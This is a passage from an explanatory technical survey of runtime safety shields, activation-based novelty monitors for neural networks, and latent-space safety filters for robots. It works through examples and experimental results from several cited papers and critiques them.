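The other percentages in the table are estimates too. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore replaces each one with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, valid for any sample size. The shield uses the least favourable values in these intervals to decide whether to allow an action.

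For the turn in the example, these are the lowest plausible rate of correct reports at heading 2 and the highest plausible rate of false reports at heading 0. The next table uses 95% intervals and assumes that the network reports 2 in exactly 52% of the test images at heading 2 and exactly 2% of those at heading 0.

| Images per heading | Reports of 2 at heading 2 | Reports of 2 at heading 0 | Lowest probability that the turn is safe |
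|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37–66% | 0.1–10.6% | 78% |
| 500 | 48–56% | 1.0–3.6% | 93% |
| 5,000 | 51–53% | 1.6–2.4% | 95.4% |
| no limit | 52% | 2% | 96.3% |

A shield with a 90% threshold blocks the turn if the designer has 50 images per heading and allows it with 500. At a 95% threshold, allowing the turn takes 5,000 images per heading. Above 96.3%, no amount of data is enough, because the network is too unreliable for a single report to justify the turn.

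In practice the designer needs more images than this. With 16 states and 16 possible reports, there are 256 intervals, and the guarantee holds only if all of them are correct. Splitting a 5% risk of error equally among them makes each interval nearly twice as wide, so the designer needs three to four times as many images for the same precision.

### Keeping every belief the data allow

Before deployment, a computer can solve a safety game, as for a grid, to work out which actions are safe in each state as if the aircraft's position were always known. At runtime the shield adds up the probabilities of the states in which a proposed action is safe, and allows the action if the total is at least a threshold $\beta$. Because the error rates are intervals, many beliefs fit the same history, and the total must reach $\beta$ for all of them.

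The exact set of beliefs soon becomes unmanageable because the number of extreme cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal therefore store only a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. After every action and report, their shield calculates where the aircraft may have moved and multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the report in that state. It then rescales the results to add up to one.

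The extremes are hard to find because both factors in the multiplication are uncertain. The shield replaces the exact products with linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies, though some impossible ones do too. A change of variables makes the rescaling linear as well, without losing precision. The shield can then find each limit by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast methods exist. With 16 states, it must update 32 limits at every step.

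Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states. The probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next report has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest if each quantity takes its least favourable value:

$$\frac{0.4\times 0.7}{0.4\times 0.7+0.6\times 0.4}\approx 0.54.$$

The most favourable values give 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and $\beta$ is 0.6, the shield blocks it. A shield that used the middle of every range would compute 0.73 and allow it.

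As a further cautious simplification, the method lets the error rates take any values in their intervals at every step, although the true rates may well be constant. All these approximations enlarge the set of beliefs, so they can cause false blocks but no additional misses. To measure their effect, Scarbro and Mangal compared the shield's scores on TaxiNet with the lowest scores they could find by sampling beliefs. The shield's scores were about 0.05 lower on average, enough to block some actions that should have passed a threshold of 0.9.

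### What the guarantee is worth

Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability with which an action that is safe in the current state keeps the aircraft safe for one more step. Scarbro and Mangal prove that, if the intervals contain the true error rates, the aircraft stays safe for $H$ steps with a probability of at least

$$(\beta\gamma)^H.$$

In their models $\gamma$ is 1, but the risk that $\beta$ permits still accumulates. With $\beta = 0.95$, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%. In tests with these settings, the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs, so the bound is pessimistic. To guarantee 95% safety over 20 steps, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.997.

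The turn from the earlier example could never meet that threshold after one image. If the heading stays the same and the network outputs 2 again for the next image, the calculated probability rises to 99.9% with unlimited data, and the shield allows the turn. But the calculation assumes that errors in the two outputs are independent. If a shadow on the taxiway caused an error in the first output, the second adds almost no information, and the 99.9% figure is unfounded.

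The intervals also cover only the uncertainty that comes from having few images. With 2,000 bright images, the interval for TaxiNet's accuracy would run from about 90% to 92%, but its accuracy in the dark is 54%. More bright images would narrow the interval further without moving it closer to the accuracy in the dark. The proof applies to the model with 16 states, so a guarantee for the aircraft would require a separate bound on the error from dividing its positions into bands.

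### Five shields on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields. The first uses only the latest report. The second keeps a single belief calculated from the best estimates. The third keeps up to 500 sampled beliefs, an under-approximation of the full set, and the fourth stores the limits described above. The fifth is a worst-case shield, which Steven Carr and colleagues introduced in 2023.

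Besides TaxiNet, the tasks were Obstacle, CartPole and Refuel. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid, and 50 states produce only three different reports. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and there are 82 states and 82 reports. In Refuel, a robot with 344 possible states must not run out of fuel but cannot directly observe whether its tank is empty. The TaxiNet error rates came from real images, while those for Obstacle and Refuel were invented.

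In every task, a trained controller proposed actions, and the shield replaced each blocked action with a random allowed one. If the shield allowed no action, the run counted as stuck. The table shows the percentages of 200 runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely, with each shield set to the threshold that produced the fewest failures.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
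| Latest report only | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Limits on all beliefs | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | too slow | too slow |
| Worst case | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | too many cases |

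On CartPole, a single report almost identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters. On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the worst-case shield and the memoryless shield have few failures only because nearly every run gets stuck with no allowed action. A taxiing aircraft in that position could presumably stop and call the pilot, but the model does not include speed, so it cannot represent this.

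On TaxiNet, the failure rate of the shield with limits was ten percentage points lower than that of the shield with a single belief, but this advantage may not be robust. In further TaxiNet runs with varying interval widths and error rates chosen to cause failures, the best result for the shield with limits was 27% failures, with 19.5% of runs getting stuck. The best result for the shield with a single belief was 29.5% failures, with 0.5% of runs getting stuck.

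If the designer instead picks the threshold that lets the most runs finish safely, the single belief completes 63% of runs safely on TaxiNet, against 53%. On Refuel, the shield that uses only the latest report then completes 97% of runs and fails in 3%, whereas the single belief completes 62% and fails in 0.5%. Perhaps the trained controller needs little correction on Refuel, so a shield does best by rarely intervening. The comparison doesn't include the controller without a shield, so it can't settle this or show how many failures the shields prevent.

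Scarbro and Mangal also tried conformal prediction, which has the network output a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every class in the set. At a confidence level of 99.5%, 12.5% of runs on simulated taxiing images failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95%, none got stuck, but 75% failed. The method doesn't use earlier images and treats all the classes in a set alike, which probably explains why reducing stuck runs increased failures so sharply.

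A decision on TaxiNet took 9.4 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and 83 milliseconds with limits. Using limits might be fast enough for a slow aircraft, but it was already impractical for the 82 states of CartPole. Sampling still worked on Refuel, at 384 milliseconds per decision, but without a guarantee.

### Dividing the map

Worst-case shields can become very large because they need a verdict for every possible list of states. Sixteen states can form 65,535 lists and fifty can form about $10^{15}$, though many of these never occur. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the work by dividing the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a map, and computing a shield for each.

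Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can block a step that leads straight into danger there. The neighbouring shield handles what happens after a safe crossing. If the robot may be in either of two parts, it can take only actions that both shields allow. Carr and colleagues prove that the combined shield never permits a step into a forbidden state. They don't show that at least one action is always allowed, and two shields that are each satisfiable could in principle have no allowed action in common, which would leave the robot stuck.

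Dividing the model cut the computation from 598 to 55 seconds on a 10 by 10 grid, but lengthened it from one second to two on a 6 by 6 grid. On a 20 by 20 grid, the undivided computation exceeded the limit of about 28 hours, while the divided one took 27 minutes. Carr and colleagues claim that their method handles environments a hundred times larger than before, but the sizes they list support a smaller gain. The largest model solved whole had 10,368 states. Among the models that only the divided method could solve, the largest with a stated size had 49,235.

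Neither kind of shield allowed a violation during or after training, while training without a shield produced an average of 3,153 violations. Dividing the model slowed learning. During training, 75% of runs reached the goal with the combined shields and 90% with a single shield, although both reached 95% afterwards. One likely cause is that each of the combined shields must assume a wider range of starting positions when the robot enters its part of the map, so it blocks some safe actions.

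These worst-case shields were far more useful than those in Scarbro and Mangal's comparison, where 99% of the Obstacle runs got stuck. The difference is probably due to the reports. In Carr and colleagues' version of Obstacle, the robot always knows whether it is on a trap, at the exit or on an ordinary cell, so every report rules out some states for certain. Scarbro and Mangal added errors to the reports, like those a neural network would make.

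### When the motion is uncertain too

All these shields assume that the designer knows how the system moves. Scarbro and Mangal's method requires the exact probability of each next state, and Carr and colleagues' method requires the set of possible next states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite case, in which the agent can observe everything relevant to safety but nobody knows the probabilities of its next states. Its method estimates an interval for each probability from samples and builds a robust Markov decision process, a model that contains every set of probabilities within the intervals. The shield must keep the agent safe for all of them, as if an opponent chose the worst values at each step.

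The designer sets one risk budget for the whole run instead of a threshold for every step. When the agent acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the expected value of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, whatever probabilities the opponent picks. The permitted risk therefore doesn't add up over time as it does with $\beta$.

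Suppose the shield allows a crash risk of at most 5%, and an action is harmless unless it takes the robot onto ice, where even the best driving leads to a crash 40% of the time. If the robot ended up on ice in 10 of 100 trials, the interval for the probability of reaching ice runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. The worst-case risk is 40% of 17.6%, or 7.0%, so the shield blocks the action. If the robot ended up on ice in 100 of 1,000 trials, the upper end falls to 12.0% and the worst-case risk to 4.8%, so the shield allows the action.

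Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound if the intervals contain the true probabilities. Under some further conditions, it also lets the agent do nearly as well as any policy that is safe for every model the intervals allow. False blocks then come mainly from wide intervals, which the designer can narrow with more samples. But a transition that never occurred in the samples may still be possible, so the designer has to know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for each.

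The experiments used three types of simulated environment, including versions of the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement. With more samples, the agent's rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. An agent whose shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards with little data but frequently broke the safety requirement. Agents with robust shields met it throughout, but there were only 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, so the evidence for their safety comes mostly from the proof. Collecting the samples also requires trying every action in every relevant state, including the dangerous ones, so in practice the method depends on a simulator or on records of earlier runs.

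## Monitors that summarise a neural network's internal activations

The error rates in TaxiNet's table apply only to images like those in its test set. If snow covers the taxiway, the table may be badly wrong, but the network still outputs a heading. Similarly, a classifier always outputs one of the classes it learned in training, even for an image that belongs to none of them. A monitor can try to detect such images from the network's activations, the numbers its neurons compute for each image. If these are unlike the activations the training images produced, the output may be unreliable.

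In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) build such a monitor after the network is trained. They pick a layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features of the image. They run the training images through the network again and record this layer's activations for each image it classifies correctly. They summarise the recordings for each class as a region. At runtime, the monitor warns if the new activations lie outside the region for the predicted class.

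A new image almost never produces exactly the same activations as an old one, so the region must over-approximate the set of recordings. If the summary is coarse, the monitor accepts too much and fails to flag some unfamiliar inputs. Over-approximation has the opposite effect in the earlier cases, such as the enforcer that blocks too much because it over-approximates the wind.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

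The monitor detects whether an image is unfamiliar to the network, which is a different question from whether the network classifies it correctly. A network that tells cats from dogs can produce all four combinations:

| Activations | The network is right | The network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | ordinary cat, no warning | dog that looks like a cat, no warning (miss) |
| Outside the region | cat in an odd pose, false warning | aeroplane, justified warning |

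Cheng and colleagues point out that their monitor warns only about patterns that did not occur in training. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, likewise prove that their monitor never warns about an image used to build it. Neither guarantee covers whether the network's answer is correct. Henzinger and colleagues also prove a stronger result. If the region is so large that no further image of a known class would enlarge it, every warning means that the image does not belong to the predicted class. In practice, a designer with a finite set of images cannot confirm that the region is that large.

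Other monitors for neural networks have the same limitation. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, explain that nobody knows the right answer while the system is running, so a monitor has to check a surrogate for correctness. They add that researchers do not yet fully understand how well these surrogates work.

### Recording which neurons are on

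Cheng and colleagues keep only one bit per neuron. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so the monitor records whether each neuron is on (positive) or off (zero). It stores the resulting bit patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that saves space by merging the parts that patterns share. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per neuron.

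To enlarge the region, the designer chooses a number $\gamma$ and adds all patterns within Hamming distance $\gamma$ of a recorded one, meaning those that differ from it in at most $\gamma$ bits. With $\gamma = 1$, if 001 was recorded, the region also includes 101, 011 and 000. In a layer of 40 neurons, a single recorded pattern gives a region of 41 patterns with $\gamma = 1$ and 821 with $\gamma = 2$.

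Decision diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most affect the score of the predicted class and let the others take any value, which makes the summary even coarser.

The monitor was tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The next table converts the reported percentages into counts for 10,000 test images, of which the network misclassified 119.

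| $\gamma$ | Warnings | Warnings about errors | False warnings | Errors without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 100 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the monitor gives no warning on 99.4% of images and nearly a third of its warnings point to real errors. But it also misses 100 of the 119 errors. With $\gamma = 0$ it catches most of them, but gives about eight false warnings for each justified one. All the test images were digits, so the experiment measures how well the monitor finds errors on familiar kinds of images, not whether it would notice a letter or a photograph.

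The monitor did better on traffic signs, where Cheng and colleagues built it only for the stop sign and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 3 reduced the warnings from 32.9% of images to 4.6%, and the share of warnings that pointed to errors rose from 10% to 55%. This is promising, but the percentages fit a sample of only 240 images. If that was the sample size, the 55% comes from six justified warnings out of 11, and the larger $\gamma$ removed 66 of 71 false warnings but missed two of the eight errors detected before.

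### Drawing boxes around the activations

For each class, Henzinger and colleagues record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron over the training images, rather than only whether the neuron is on or off. These intervals form a box with one dimension per neuron. Storing a box takes two numbers per neuron, however many training images there are, and checking a new image takes at most two comparisons per neuron.

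Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with two neurons and five training images, which produce these activations:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Second neuron | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A single box around all five images spans 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. Plotted as points, the first three images lie in the box's upper left corner and the other two along its lower edge, with a large gap between the two groups. If the designer groups the points before drawing boxes, the first three get a box spanning 0.1 to 0.2 for the first neuron and 0.5 to 1.0 for the second, and the other two get a box spanning 0.6 to 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.3. Together the small boxes cover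 an eighth of the area of the large one. The table shows the results for four new images under each summary.

| New activations | On-off pattern | One large box | Two small boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.7), among the first three points | accept | accept | accept |
| (0.5, 0.6), in the gap | accept | accept | warn |
| (0.3, 0.8), just outside a small box | accept | accept | warn |
| (3, 4), far from all points | accept | warn | warn |

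The on-off monitor accepts everything because both neurons are on in every case. The large box accepts the image in the gap, although nothing like it occurred in training. The small boxes exclude it, but they also exclude the third image, which may be ordinary. If every training image had its own box, each box would be a single point, and the monitor would warn about almost every new image.

Henzinger and colleagues form the groups with k-means clustering, which puts nearby points in the same group. They increase the number of groups until adding another improves the fit by less than a threshold $\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ therefore gives more and smaller boxes.

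To measure how much empty space the boxes still contain for a given $\tau$, Wu and colleagues divide the large box into a grid, with as many intervals per dimension as there are training points, and count the cells that the small boxes touch. In the example, the small boxes touch seven of the 25 cells, a coverage of 28%. The grid only measures coarseness, which the designer adjusts by changing $\tau$.

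Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the activations of misclassified training images. If a new image's activations fall into both kinds of box, the monitor outputs "uncertain". Many uncertain outputs mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network itself does not separate its correct decisions from its mistakes. Smaller boxes usually eliminated the uncertain outputs, but they warn that this can happen just because the boxes have shrunk to single points.

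### What the early experiments found

To test the boxes on novel images, Henzinger and colleagues trained each network on only some of the classes in a dataset and then showed it images from all of them. On MNIST, a box monitor covering four layers took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check 10,000 images. The on-off monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the images for one layer of 40 neurons, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. The 8 seconds apparently exclude clustering, which they list separately at 159 seconds. With clustering included, the boxes take over three times as long to build as the on-off monitor, but a designer builds them only once, and they run about eight times as fast.

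Monitoring several layers was more useful than using tighter shapes. The monitor accepts an image only if every monitored layer does, and when the network had been trained on few classes, several layers together detected more than any single layer. Henzinger and colleagues also tried "octagons", which are boxes with additional limits on pairs of neurons. Octagons in one layer took 121 seconds, detected less than boxes in four layers and raised more false warnings.

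Henzinger and colleagues then added the test images of the known classes to the boxes, to imitate a monitor with enough data. The false warnings disappeared, while detection of novel images often barely changed. The first result was guaranteed, because the monitor was tested on the same images and cannot warn about images used to build it. It doesn't show how many false warnings would remain on fresh images. The second result is more informative, because the boxes could have grown to include the novel images too, and mostly they did not. For traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes were too small at first, and the researchers had to use a coarser clustering and enlarge each box by 10%.

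Their detection rates combine novel inputs with ordinary mistakes on known classes, because they count every wrong prediction outside the boxes as a detection. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network's accuracy on known classes fell as low as 71%. If nine classes were known in that case, the test contained about 2,600 ordinary mistakes and only 1,000 novel images.

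Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test, giving a network trained on digits 10,000 pictures of digits and 10,000 of clothing. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of $\tau$. At the output layer, the monitors raised few false warnings but missed many abnormal images, because most settings made the boxes too coarse. Shrinking the boxes reduced the misses, and in most cases false warnings increased only when $\tau$ fell below 0.1. For four of the ten digits, changing $\tau$ made no difference. The best layer to monitor was the last one for the digit network, but usually the fourth from last for a network trained on clothing. They found no rule for predicting which layer would be best.

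### When the network merges what the monitor should separate

All these summaries rely on the assumption, which Henzinger and colleagues state explicitly, that images of different classes produce different activations near the output. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measures the distance from each class's typical activations had an AUROC of 53.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random novel image as more unusual than a random familiar one.

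The network had never needed the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so many dogs produced the same activations as cats. Smaller boxes cannot separate images that overlap in this way. The network is itself an abstraction, and it has discarded the relevant detail before the monitor sees anything. (Safe and unsafe situations can overlap in the same way in a learned world model.)

To estimate how much such overlap matters, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and novel images. A real monitor could not be trained this way, because nobody knows the novel images in advance. Even with this advantage and activations from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed more than five points below 100% on a difficult test. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce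 it.

Irrelevant activations cause further errors. When Li and colleagues restricted the distance measure to the combinations of neurons that best revealed one kind of novelty, the detector's AUROC rose by over ten points on average. But the best combinations for one kind could make the detector worse at finding others. Irrelevant activations also affect a box, because it treats every neuron as equally important. Trained probes, which monitor language models' activations, partly avoid this problem by learning from labelled examples of what they should detect.

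Detectors that use the network's confidence instead can miss many novel images. Henzinger and colleagues found that networks are often just as confident about novel images as about familiar ones. Li and colleagues found that, across 14 networks, confidence-based detectors missed over 60% of novel images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

A network may also correctly read images that look unlike its training data, such as scans from a different hospital. Li and colleagues argue that designers often want a network to cope with such images, in which case a monitor that flags all of them is a nuisance.

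### Boxes against newer detectors

The early experiments used small networks and few competing methods. Later tools made broader comparisons easier. *Monitizer* (2024) offers 19 monitors, 9 datasets and 15 networks, and tunes a monitor to the user's objective. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares a new version of the boxes with 11 other detectors on larger image networks.

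Instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, this version of the monitor computes a score by counting how many monitored values lie outside the nearest box. A designer can choose the score that triggers a warning. If the network's classification is uncertain, the monitor averages the scores for all classes, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each class. The monitor also covers earlier layers that scan the image for local features. Recording every position in these layers would make the boxes too sensitive to where an object appears, so the monitor keeps only the minimum, the maximum and the share of active positions for each feature.

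The table gives the AUROC in per cent for this score and for the best of the other detectors in each test. "Different" images come from unrelated collections, and "similar" ones resemble the training images. The last three networks learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Network | Different: boxes | Different: best other | Similar: boxes | Similar: best other |
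|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 classes | 94.5 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 90.6 |
| ResNet-18, 100 classes | 88.7 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-18, 200 classes | 94.8 | 94.0 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 classes | 95.1 | 96.5 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| ViT-B/16, 1,000 classes | 92.0 | 92.8 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Swin-T, 1,000 classes | 93.0 | 93.2 | 83.0 | 79.0 |

Boxes remain competitive on these networks, and no detector does best in every case. The comparison on the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T omits SCALE, the detector that beat the boxes on ResNet-50. It also omits the original yes-or-no boxes and the on-off patterns, so it does not show how the monitors of 2018 to 2021 would rank today.

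Some of the early findings still hold. The boxes take little computation. For the network with 100 classes, building them took a minute, most of it spent running the network on the training images. Classification took 4 seconds, and scoring added 0.8 seconds. Very small boxes cause problems when data are scarce. With 100 classes and few images in each, using more boxes slightly worsened the detection of similar images, whereas with ten classes it helped.

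Watching more layers improves detection only in some cases. For the network with 100 classes, adding earlier layers to the last one raised the AUROC from 83.5% to 88.0% for images unlike the training data, but lowered it from 79.6% to 77.5% for images similar to it. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, which the similar images share with the training data.

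A monitor with an AUROC of 79% can still give many false warnings. On ResNet-50, a threshold that catches 95% of the similar novel images also flags 66% of the familiar ones. If one image in a hundred were novel, only about one warning in 70 would be justified. An enforcer that stopped the system at every warning would stop it for two thirds of familiar images. Raising the threshold would prevent many of these unnecessary stops, but more novel images would pass without a warning.

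## Safety filters that run on a learned world model

Safety filters for drones and walking robots use equations that treat the robot as a moving point to predict what will happen if it carries out a command. A monitor on a network's activations can warn that an image is unfamiliar, but it doesn't make such predictions. Nobody can write comparable equations for an open bag of sweets hanging from a robot's gripper, because the bag is soft and the sweets roll around inside it, out of sight of the cameras. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how such a scene changes when the robot acts. It represents the scene as a list of numbers called the latent state, and researchers call a filter that relies on a world model of this kind a latent safety filter.

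Training determines which details a world model's latent state keeps, so engineers may discover only through experiments that it lacks something relevant to safety. By contrast, an engineer who models a legged robot as a point knows that this leaves out the legs.

### Predicting a spill before it happens

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a latent safety filter for a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state $z$, and a transition model predicts the next latent state from $z$ and the robot's action $a$. A failure classifier $\ell(z)$ outputs a negative number if any sweets have fallen out and a positive number otherwise. The training data were 1,000 recordings of random motions, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills, with the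 failures labelled by hand.

Like a shield, the filter has to look ahead, because once the robot has jerked up the closed end of the bag, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next. The filter therefore also needs a value function $V(z)$, which is negative if failure has become unavoidable. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation

$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

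where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over predictions if the model gives several. A state is therefore only as safe as the worse of two things, its present condition and the best situation the robot can reach from it. Suppose $\ell$ is 0.5 just after the jerk and −1 once sweets lie on the table. Every action after the jerk leads to a spill, so $V$ is already −1.

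A shield on a hand-made grid solves the same kind of problem cell by cell. That is impossible here, because the latent state for the bag consists of about 98,000 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues instead approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which requires no further real spills. To make the learning converge, they use a discounted version of the equation, with a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

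$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The discount also introduces a small error. If $\ell$ stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure, where it drops to −1, the discounted value $n$ steps before the failure is $1-2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is positive seven steps before the failure, so the filter would classify the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the earlier the filter detects such failures.

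While the robot works, the filter predicts the latent state $\hat z'$ that would follow the proposed action and applies the rule

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} \text{the proposed action} & \text{if } V(\hat z') > \varepsilon,\\ \text{the safest known action} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$\varepsilon$ could be zero if the value function were exact. Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 for the bag to allow for errors and delays. The filter makes this decision 15 times per second.

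In a simulated task, an arm had to pull a block out from between two others without knocking them over. During one unsafe attempt, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

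### How close it comes to a filter that knows the true state

Nobody can calculate the correct verdict for every position of a bag of sweets, so Nakamura and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. A standard numerical method gives the correct verdict for every position and heading of this car. They used the same learning method to train one filter on the true state and another on overhead images and the car's heading. The table gives the share of all states in each category.

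| | Filter with the true state | Latent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, judged safe | 77.1% | 75.9% |
| Safe, judged unsafe (false block) | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe, judged safe (miss) | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Unsafe, judged unsafe | 20.9% | 21.7% |

The latent filter makes slightly more errors in total than the filter with the true state, but fewer misses. Its safest known actions are almost as good. From 250 states in which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, it kept the car safe in 240, compared with 246 for the other filter. This is an easy test for a world model, because the overhead image shows everything relevant and 2,000 recordings of random driving cover most situations.

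For the bag of Skittles, they trained a deliberately unsafe policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. Without the filter, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With it, the policy spilled sweets in four, and only a single Skittle in three of those. A carefully trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not seem to hinder it.

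The filter also worked for Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represents the two kinds of bag similarly, but the transition model has learned only how Skittles bags move.

### Missing right turns and imaginary escapes

The gaps in the recordings determine whether the filter errs towards false blocks or misses. In another test with the car, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe even when the car could have avoided the obstacle by turning right. The equation for $V$ uses the best available action, so leaving out one of the robot's actions can lower $V$ but never raise it.

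The value can be too high when the model lacks experience of a danger. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a model on recordings in which the car never entered a forbidden rectangle. When they had the model predict a drive into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it searches for the action with the highest value, and an action that leads to an imaginary escape gets a high one.

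To detect these predictions, Seo and colleagues train several additional networks to predict the next latent state. Where there are many recordings, the networks have learned to agree, and where there are few, they tend to differ. If their disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $u_{\max}$, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure, by replacing $\ell(z)$ with

$$\min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(u_{\max}-u)\bigr\},$$

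where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The value function then includes the risk of entering unfamiliar territory, so the filter can steer away before the robot gets there. It must judge the whole step, meaning the latent state together with the action. The state predicted after an imaginary escape looks perfectly ordinary, and a detector that examined only latent states recognised just 56% of unsafe states in a test with the car.

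The threshold comes from conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses recordings held back from training. The designer sets the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of these recordings would exceed it. This limits how often the filter rejects familiar situations, but does not bound how many unfamiliar ones get through. The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold in a test where none of the training recordings contained a failure.

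| Threshold | Safe states judged unsafe | Unsafe states judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 15% | 4% |
| calibrated value | 7% | 5% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 2% | 57% |

In this case, the danger of setting the threshold too high far outweighs the inconvenience of setting it too low. A designer would have needed examples of the failure to produce this table, so the calibration uses only familiar recordings.

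In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The test covered 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without an uncertainty threshold | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With a threshold on lack of knowledge | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
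| With a threshold on all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last two filters differ in what they count as uncertainty. If a block sometimes slips and sometimes doesn't, more recordings won't make the outcome predictable. Seo and colleagues try to subtract this randomness so that the threshold responds only to a lack of data. A filter that counts both kinds of uncertainty prevented slightly more failures, but left the robot unable to finish more than a quarter of the runs. Even the better filter replaced over a third of all actions.

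### What the camera cannot show

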